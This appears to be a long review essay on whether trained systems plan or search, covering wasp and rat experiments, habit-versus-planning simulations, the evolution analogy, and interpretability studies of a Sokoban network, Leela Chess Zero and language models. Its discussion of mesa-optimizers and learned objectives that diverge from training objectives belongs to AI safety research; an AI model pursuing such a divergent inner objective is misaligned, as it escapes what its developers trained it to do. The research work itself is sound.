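| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* wasps, each tested with 15 displacements | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, and the rest gave up or didn't finish |

The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He left out the Peckhams' result, which contradicted Fabre's, even though both appear in the same paragraph of what Keijzer identifies as Wooldridge's likely source.

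The repeated visit may also be less stupid than it looks. Wasps of some species turn round inside the nest to pull the prey in, so skipping the visit would require a new movement. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time was probably an adaptation, because prey can get stuck in the tunnel. The wasps are flexible in other ways. Baerends and his wife marked individuals and found that a wasp looks after several nests at different stages, inspects each one and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings, sometimes a day later.

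None of this shows that a wasp plans. A wasp that breaks the loop may be following another inherited rule, such as "skip the visit after several failures". Repeating the loop may also be a sensible response to prey that keeps sliding away, which Teschner saw happen naturally on sandy slopes. An observer can therefore learn little about the computation behind the behaviour from a single unusual test, whatever the result.

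### Devaluing the reward

Psychologists who study rats have a better test. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The food may have strengthened the pressing, or the rat may press because it expects the food and wants it. The rat behaves the same way in either case until experimenters change how much it values the food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type for free. They then gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the other half, the control group, an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe creating the aversion by letting rats eat sucrose pellets and then making them ill with an injection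 of lithium chloride. Finally, Adams and Dickinson let their rats press the lever again, but pressing it produced no food. If it had, the rats could have learned from the taste to stop pressing, and the experiment would not have tested what they expected.

In both 1981 experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than control rats. The researchers checked that the aversions were comparably strong in the two groups, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

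Suppose a Q-learning agent in the rat's place has stored a value of 10 for pressing the lever, then falls ill after eating pellets elsewhere. Nothing has happened at the lever to change the 10, so the agent presses as much as before. An agent that stores "the lever gives a pellet" separately from "a pellet is worth 10" can lower the second number and stop pressing immediately. The rats behaved like the second agent, which is good evidence that they predicted at least one step ahead. It doesn't show that they compared long sequences of actions.

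The value that the animal consults can be out of date. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats fell ill once after drinking a sugar solution, and they then pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar again. Robert Rescorla, another psychologist, found that the illness had an effect even without the second taste. The 2005 experiments helped reconcile the findings. In them, rats learned to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats immediately performed the action closest to the sugar less often, but they performed the earlier one less often only if they had tasted the sugar again. The researchers concluded that different processes control the two actions, even though one animal performs both in a short sequence.

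### How planned actions become habits

With long training, the devaluation effect can disappear, and the rat keeps pressing the lever for pellets it would refuse to eat. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when rats press freely in long sessions. But when a 30-second tone signalled that food was available, rats' pressing still depended on the food's value after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses.

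Bouton's group found that rats formed a habit when they could earn a pellet during every tone, but not when they could earn one during only half of the tones, even though the researchers had matched the number of rewards. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable. Moving a rat that has formed a habit to a different place, or giving it an unexpected reward, can make its behaviour sensitive to the goal again, so the habit seems to suppress planned control without erasing it.

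Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of this pattern in their 2005 paper *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In their account, the brain has one controller that plans with a model and another that uses cached values. Each tracks the uncertainty of its own estimates, and the more certain one controls behavior. The planner should dominate early in training because each thing it learns about the world can affect many predictions, so it makes good use of a few experiences. But working through long sequences is error-prone even with more experience, while cached values start out unreliable and become accurate with repetition. Control should therefore pass to the cached values in a familiar task and return to the planner when things become uncertain.

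This theory has been influential, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the devaluation effect as a key test for models of its kind. It also says that researchers have repeatedly replicated the effect in animals and humans. The claim about humans now looks doubtful. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, list three failed attempts to replicate the best-known human result, in which people kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it. In their own experiment, 107 students earned money instead of food, and the researchers then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day did. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports the same negative result in three more experiments, which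 changed the effect of pressing instead of the value of the reward.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that many apparent habits in earlier human studies came from weak devaluation. People who weren't really full, or who wanted the snack for later, kept pressing because they still wanted the food. When the researchers reanalysed data from two of those studies, they found that habit-like behaviour depended on how well the devaluation had worked. People who still wanted the food resemble the route planner with an outdated price, which an observer could easily mistake for the signpost.

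### Where planning pays

Planning takes time and energy, so selection should favour it only where it helps. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulations to look for such conditions. A prey animal had to cross a 15 by 15 grid to a refuge at least 14 moves away. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It pursued the prey three quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

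Some of the prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 states before each move, using Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo Zero does. With all four directions open, they could look at most six moves ahead. Other prey acted from habit. Each had a library of complete routes on which planning prey had survived. It picked one and followed it to the end whatever the predator did. If it survived, it became more likely to pick that route again.

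The researchers first simulated open water, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Planning prey survived more often and gained more from extra planning when they could see farther. But habitual prey did about as well as the best planners at all five ranges. The successful routes were nearly all alike, because creeping along the edge of the grid worked wherever the predator started.

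On simulated land, the prey could see the whole grid except where obstacles blocked its view. The researchers generated 200 layouts with different amounts of clutter. With very little or a lot of clutter, habit and planning again gave similar survival rates. Planning did clearly better in between, where open areas alternated with cover (p < 10⁻⁴, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two strategies were equally good). There the best route depended on what the predator did, and planning prey hid behind obstacles or lured the predator the wrong way. When the researchers restricted the prey's vision in these layouts, the planners lost their advantage.

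Mugan and MacIver then compared the layouts with measurements of real habitats. Planning beat habit in the layouts that resembled land, but not in those that resembled flat seabeds or coral reefs. They suggest that the move onto land, which let vertebrates see about a hundred times farther, may have helped planning evolve. Fish have a fast escape reflex that depends on a specialized nerve cell, and this circuit disappears from the vertebrate line after amphibians. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, which summarizes this line of work, adds that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so it has little time to think.

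This fits the 2019 argument about when training favours search. The predator's starting position varied in every setting, but planning helped only where the predator's movements called for different routes.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to habit. The habitual prey committed to a whole route and couldn't react if the predator changed direction, whereas even a simple animal following the rule "move away from the nearest threat" can. Mugan and MacIver designed it this way to isolate the effect of a fixed sequence of actions. A trained policy network would look at the predator's position before each move, so it might close much of the gap in survival. The planning prey also had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, which no real animal has. And because the simulations measured survival under each strategy without simulating evolution, they show where planning would be an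 advantage but not that it would evolve there.

Prey survived nearly as often with a mixed strategy as with constant planning, and the difference was not significant. The mixed strategy followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when the prey was entering or crossing well-connected areas. Selection could therefore favor animals that have both controllers.

### From natural selection to gradient descent

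Evolution shows that a process without foresight, which only scores results, can produce both fixed responses and planning. It also gives a reason to doubt that "is this system an optimizer?" has a single answer. A well-trained rat presses a lever whether or not it still wants the food, and the same rat may work out a new path through a maze. A network could likewise search on some inputs and use stored responses on others, so an experimenter who tests only one kind of input could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

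Evolution adjusts genes, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, a difference the neuroscientist Anthony Zador discussed in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons each one leads to, so a complete wiring list would be several hundred thousand times too long for the genome. Genes therefore have to specify rules for growing a brain, and much of the detail comes from development and learning. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit because it sets every weight directly.

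Evolution and gradient descent also use different feedback. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares evolution to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt, a single bit of information about millions of decisions. Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight after every batch of examples.

These differences weaken the analogy where the case for learned search relies on compression. If the genome is too small for a list of good responses, selection pressure strongly favours a compact general method for finding them. A network with billions of weights, each with its own slope, has much more room for particular responses. Some pressure towards general methods still seems to remain, because no network is large enough to store an answer to every sentence or chess position it might meet. But a general method need not be a search,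 as the one-weight model that multiplied by 0.5 showed.

Another objection is that the analogy compares the wrong things. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that evolution never shaped anyone's values directly. It shaped a learning process and some reward circuits, and people acquired their values by learning within a lifetime. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to that lifetime learning, since both directly adjust the network that acts. The gap between genetic fitness and human wishes would then be weak evidence about the gap between a training objective and a model's objective. The relationship between people's values and their own reward signals would be better evidence.

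Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, drew a related distinction in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). Unlike a mesa-optimizer, a steered optimizer is built to learn and plan from the start, and another part of the system directs it with rewards and other signals while it runs. Byrnes thinks the human brain works like a steered optimizer within a lifetime, and that engineers might build AI on the same pattern. Such a system would belong with the designed planners of the last section. Its objectives could still drift from those the steering signals were meant to produce.

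Pope's mapping seems better than the original for questions about what a model ends up valuing, but it is less helpful on whether training creates a planner. Selection has already equipped a rat's brain for planning before the rat reaches the lever, and the devaluation experiments show lifetime learning turning planned actions into habits. A network usually starts from random weights, so gradient descent has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning to produce a planner. Evolution is therefore still the closer comparison for the origin of planning, despite the bottleneck.

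Hubinger and colleagues claimed little for the comparison between evolution and machine learning. They chose the term "mesa-optimizer" partly to replace "optimization daemon", an older term that came from discussions of humans and evolution and that they thought made people picture something too human. In a footnote, they write that they don't expect the comparison to stand up to intense scrutiny, and call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An existence proof shows that optimization can produce planners, but not how often it will. Over billions of years and in every habitat, natural selection has left most organisms without any planning, but the proportion that plan can't be carried over to gradient descent, which works on different material with much better feedback.

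## Can a network learn to search without being built to?

Gradient descent, like natural selection, has produced something that looks like planning in systems that weren't designed to plan. The two best-studied cases are a small network that solves the puzzle game Sokoban and the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Both networks represent future moves internally and use them to choose the next move. It is harder to establish that either network searches, meaning that it compares several possible futures and chooses one. The group that has studied the Sokoban network most closely first doubted that it searches, but later concluded that it does.

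### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, earns 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

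Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained agents with model-free reinforcement learning. The network had no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game, but its architecture was flexible enough to learn many kinds of procedure. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board and updates every square of it from the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The version that later researchers examined runs its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine rounds of computation. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

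The network uses the same weights on every pass through its layers, so gradient descent doesn't have to learn each round of a search separately, as it would in a transformer. Guez and colleagues built this loop into the network, and training determined what the network computes in it.

Their evidence that the network plans was behavioural. The network learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when it had extra time. Experimenters give it extra time by showing it the opening position repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7% (a later paper from the same group gives this figure for ten steps). A rule that needs only one pass wouldn't benefit from extra steps.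 Planning would, but so would learned reactions that take several steps to settle, so the result doesn't show what the network computes during those steps.

### Reading a plan from the network

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network can hold one without having searched for it, just as the signpost in the route example holds a direction. Under their definition, search compares plans, which may be partial.

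The researchers looked for plans with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's internal values. For each square, their most useful probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. The researchers therefore altered the internal values until the probe's output changed to a different direction, then checked whether the agent pushed the box that way. It did in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three other directions worked. They added the second count because the agent tended to avoid pushes that would trap the box. A similar probe for the agent's own route was fairly accurate, but altering the internal values to change its output affected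 the agent's moves in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the second count.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level. The plan that the probe read was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training seems to have favoured circling because it gives the network more rounds of computation before it makes a push that it can't undo.

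Yet Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They saw it replace one plan with another, but never found two plans present at once or any internal value that rated a plan. The thinking time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. On this evidence, the network repeatedly refines a single plan.

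Bush and colleagues studied a network of the same design at about the same time and described something closer to search. Their criteria were that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To test whether the agent acted on its plans, they made 200 levels in which it could take either a short or a long route, and added values to the network's memory that marked the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer they changed. It pushed a box along a long route in 56% to 81% of trials. Random changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34%.

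Bush and colleagues also tracked the plan from round to round. It grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several pieces growing at once, and the network sometimes abandoned a short route that turned out to be blocked. They said this resembled parallelized bidirectional search, but acknowledged that the description is based on looking at examples. A probe also can't show what makes one piece of a plan grow and another vanish.

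### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out the mechanism from the network's values and weights, without using probes. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers the size of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and found 59 that hold parts of routes, which they called path channels. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Of the other 37 channels, some hold the next move or the positions of targets, and the researchers could not interpret 21.

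As a simplified example of how the network fills in a route, suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a box on square 2 and its target on square 6. The finished plan is a high value in the "box right" channel on squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, because pushing the box right from square 5 moves it to square 6.

Some weights respond to the picture of the board and mark squares near important objects, here square 2, where the box stands, and square 5, beside the target. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, then extend the plan from these squares. A forward kernel raises the value on square 3, because a box that leaves square 2 to the right arrives there. A backward kernel raises the value on square 4, because a box that leaves square 4 to the right arrives on square 5. The completed plan now connects square 2 to square 5.

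On its own, the forward kernel would also mark square 6 and carry the box past its target. A negative contribution from the target square cancels this, and walls have the same effect. Similar kernels link the channels for different directions, so a route can turn. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a route tends to turn only where something blocks it.

Negative values also erase bad routes. When a growing route reaches a wall, the wall's negative value spreads back along it through the same kernels that built it. The route fades, and another branch can grow in its place. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20 by 20 level, where a chain growing backward from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. When they forced the value at the wall to be positive, the bad route remained and continued straight through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same change stopped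 a route from fading in 85% of cases for pushes far in the future, and in 49% for pushes coming soon.

If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another on the square where the routes split. Within a step or two, only the slightly stronger route remains. When the researchers built a level with two equally good routes and set the suppressing weights to zero, both routes stayed active. Channels for pushes more than about ten steps away do not suppress one another in this way, so the network can plan to push one box right through a square and another box down through the same square later.

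To choose a move, the network copies the box's route into channels for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. It adds a route from the agent to the box and extracts the first step.

### Testing the account

The researchers tested whether the path channels carry the plan by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier rounds. The network could still recompute this information from the current picture, but it couldn't carry a plan forward. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference in number doesn't explain the gap.

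In another test, they changed the channels to make the agent take a different move than the one it was about to take. The scores are the percentage of cases, from a set of 10,000 moves, in which they could induce some other move, so these scores correspond to the lenient count in the earlier work.

| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7% |
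| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, through the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, through the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning because those channels sit just before the output and hold a decision the network has already made. The 86.3% for box routes is stronger evidence. Agent routes score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was.

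Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers make the network work on larger boards. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, and could solve a simple zigzag level only up to 15 by 15. On larger boards, the marks faded before the two ends of a route could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve the zigzag level up to 25 by 25 and the level with the dead end at 40 by 40. Larger multipliers could leave it stuck in loops.

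Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. The evidence is unusually detailed because an account of the weights applies to every level, whereas probes and interventions are tested level by level. But the account is incomplete and covers only one architecture and one game.

### Does it search, and for what?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They had earlier tried and failed to find a value for each plan. In their new account, the strength of a route's marks both encodes the route and scores it, which may be why a probe for a separate score found nothing.

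This score differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a long route should score lower than a short one, but the strength of the marks doesn't fall with length. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first. To test whether length itself mattered, the researchers put two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network finished both and kept the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

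In the terms of the 2019 paper, the mesa-objective is something like "connect the box to a target", which in ordinary play gives nearly the same results as the training objective. The gap between the two objectives is harmless here, but the evidence for it is better than in the case of the CoinRun agent, because it comes from the network's computation as well as its behaviour.

The conclusion seems right for routes. The network generates alternatives, rates them and keeps one, and altering the ratings or removing the competition between alternatives changes the result as predicted. The conclusion is less secure for whole levels, where the agent also has to decide which box goes to which target and in what order. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. Anyone who thinks a search must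 score complete solutions by their predicted reward could reasonably say that this network only comes close to searching.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela's network is a harder case. It is a transformer with about 109 million weights, roughly 85 times as many as the Sokoban network, and it makes one pass per move with no loop. The Sokoban agent learned from rewards alone, whereas Leela's network learned to predict the choices of a tree search. If Leela's network looks ahead, the reason may be that the best way to predict a search's choices was to do some of the same work.

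Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela's policy network alone on about 22,500 puzzles. Each puzzle has one winning line, and a smaller version of Leela failed to solve them. The researchers counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn, after the opponent's reply.

The researchers began with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as a missing piece, that altered which move Leela preferred. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the internal values for one square with those from the corrupted copy. A sharp drop in Leela's probability for the right move meant that the square held information the network needed. Replacing the values for the square where the third move would land had an average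 effect equivalent to lowering a probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the equivalent drop was only to about 37%.

Information about the third move also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions, which here are the squares of the board. One head in a late layer often copies from the third move's destination to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability of the correct first move. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Blocking what these heads copy from the third move's destination had an effect this large in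 60% of puzzles, which suggests that the network computes what the piece could do from there.

Finally, a probe identified the third move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The probe shows that the network represents the future move, and the interventions show that it uses that representation.

These results apply to a narrow selection of positions. The first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square in 83% of these puzzles, usually because the player sacrifices a piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers examined only the winning line and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Following one line is look-ahead, while search, as they use the term, requires considering more than one.

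### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on longer puzzles. The fifth move often affected Leela's choice of the first. The seventh had a faint but detectable effect, and seems to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also does so from later moves, so the network appears to have learned a pattern that it applies at several distances. But that head matters mainly when the opponent recaptures on the square the player has just moved to, and in some other kinds of puzzle no single head matters much.

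Cruz also found 609 positions with two good first moves, and Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. The two moves begin different lines, A and B. Disrupting the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to begin with A, and disrupting the square of A's third move often made it more likely to begin with B. This is what we would expect if the network compared the two lines by what happens later in them.

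This is the best evidence that Leela's policy network does something like search, but it is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network. Leela's policy was already split between moves in the positions tested, the effects were smaller than with a single line, and nobody has found the component that weighs the options. Two learned patterns, each favoring its own first move, could produce the same result. Cruz concedes that these methods can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

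### Solutions that don't reach the output

Even when a network clearly looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues examined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same filters that gave them 23,601 solved ones.

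The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention link still lowered the probability of the right move. But later layers outweighed the look-ahead by favouring moves that keep the player's own king safe and limit the opponent's threats. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

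To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers changed the network's internal values just before the final layers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than release suppressed answers. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play would help with many of them whatever had caused the failure. The result makes a learned preference for safety a likely cause but doesn't show how the network implements it.

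The training objective did not cause these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that supplies Leela's training targets on these positions, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move. If the positions had come up in training, gradient descent would have pushed the network towards the solution. The network seems to have applied a habit that suits ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong. The value part of the network, which estimates who will win, also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles.

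### Which definitions do the networks meet?

The first three rows of the table distinguish abilities that people often group together as planning. The remaining rows apply definitions from the third section. Most of these entries are judgments based on the evidence above, since the studies tested planning and look-ahead.

| | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Represents future steps and uses them | Yes | Yes, in the puzzles studied |
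| Improves its plan if given more time | Yes | No, since it makes one pass of fixed length |
| Compares alternatives | Yes, between routes | Some evidence, for two lines |
| Internal search, explicit objective | Arguably, for routes | Not established |
| Converges despite disturbance | Yes, unless a box is stuck | Yes, against opponents it usually beats |
| Intentional stance | Yes | Yes, with lapses |
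| Adapts if its actions have other effects | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

The Sokoban network does well on Flint's test, in which a system must return to its target after a disturbance. Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on it, and when they stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues saw it change its plan when walls appeared or vanished during a level.

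The assumption that Leela wants to win predicts most of its moves, but it fails on the forgotten puzzles, where the network works out a checkmate and then plays something safer. An observer who saw only the moves would conclude that the network had missed the mate. Dennett's strategy considers only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a solution that the network never found from one that it found and discarded.

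Neither network is likely to pass the last test. The Sokoban network would probably fail because the weights in its forward and backward kernels store the fact that a push moves a box one square. If a push moved the box two squares instead, the frozen kernels would still extend routes one square at a time, and the plans would be wrong. Fixing the plans would require retraining the network or editing the kernels. None of these studies tested such a change, though Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly altered rules.

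## Do language models search when they answer?

A language model is a transformer like Leela's network, but it is trained mostly on human writing instead of the choices of a search program. To answer a question, the surrounding software runs one forward pass over the text so far, which gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again with the same weights, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Some products generate several answers and choose among them. Whether any of this is search depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, since the conclusion can differ for a single pass, for the model together with the text it writes, and for the surrounding program.

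### Looking ahead within one pass

The final output of a language model's forward pass is a set of scores for thousands of tokens, much like an image classifier's scores for its labels, and the software often takes the top one. One could call this a search, but a search inside the pass would have to compare possible continuations before producing the scores. Researchers have mostly looked for the weaker ability to represent a word several tokens before writing it.

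Rhyme is useful for testing whether a model plans ahead because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found internal activity representing "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. In a test on 25 poems, adding activity for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time, and the model also changed the words leading up to it. The same kind of change at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

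Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested the same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to turn the description back into an internal state. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, the habit with a house and the carrots with cheese, then converted the original and edited descriptions into internal states. When they added the difference between these states to the model's own state at the line break, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can include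 false details, so the successful edits are better evidence of a plan than the descriptions are.

### Why a readable future word isn't a plan

A probe that predicts a later word from a model's internal values doesn't show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future numbers from its internal values, but continuing the sequence requires no planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word has two causal effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits (backward planning).

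The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why both conditions are needed. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" either way, so that word doesn't depend on "Austin". Claude's couplet meets both conditions, since changing the rhyme also changed the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and a model can only choose "an" over "a" reliably if it anticipates the noun. When the correct word was "a", all the models chose it more than 80% of the time. When it was "an", only the 14-billion-weight model did, and the two smallest models always wrote "a".

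To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, extra networks that re-express part of a model's activity as a small number of active features, most of which stand for a recognizable concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mid-sized models' errors. Neither change did much to sentences that call for "a", which the models write by default. The effect on "an" became much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, so these features mostly raise the probability of "an" through intermediate steps, not directly.

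Planning one word ahead is a modest achievement, and the results for whole lines were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, it got the sound it had to match from the end of the first, which requires no plan for the line. But replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound made the larger models switch to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so they did some forward planning.

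They then tested for backward planning. They took the second line a model had written normally and the one it had written with the replaced features, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. If the model had planned the altered line around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the altered line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. The larger models did seem to use a few features to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", but the researchers found these features in only a small minority of couplets.

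### The same information, used and unused

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* how misleading a probe can be. They studied three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at sizes up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then used activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues applied to Leela, to replace the internal values at the line break with values from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the other poem's rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the change had almost no effect, because those models still relied on the rhyming word in the first line.

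A likely explanation is that the line break collects information from the word before it whether or not later computation uses it. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. The main patching test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% estimate is uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the contrast between the models is large.

In still smaller models, the choice of rhyme can come very late in the text. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, suppressed the expected rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and added the word "around" at each position in a four-line poem. The probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46%, but only when the change was made at the last token before the rhyme. The rest of the line was already in the prompt by then, so this is weak evidence of planning a line. Jacopin first presented the result as a replication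 of the Claude finding but later corrected that claim, because the same change at the line break has no effect in these models.

The network made its choice early in that last pass and kept it. Adding a contradictory feature in later layers, at up to twice the strength, didn't reverse it. Jacopin suggests that networks with up to 16 layers search for a rhyme and that deeper ones can also commit to it, but the evidence comes from only two models, which also differ in their training. "Search" here means that rhyming words appear in the middle layers, and no experiment showed the network comparing them. The Sokoban network's computation looked like search partly because it could abandon a route that hit a wall, and a network that can't drop an early choice lacks that ability.

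Results from these small open models may not apply to the strongest commercial models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size, and think that models may learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. The Claude results already go beyond what they saw in Qwen-3. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since a 70-billion-parameter model failed Ma and Rui's test and a 27-billion-parameter model passed it.

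### Holding several futures

A search must consider at least two possible destinations, and even a model that plans both forward and backward may consider only one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that models represent options they don't take. It compared how much information a model's internal values held about correct branches the model hadn't chosen with how much they held about unrelated decoys. For one model, the first amount was 7.6 times the second on a short version of the task and about 1.5 times on a longer one.

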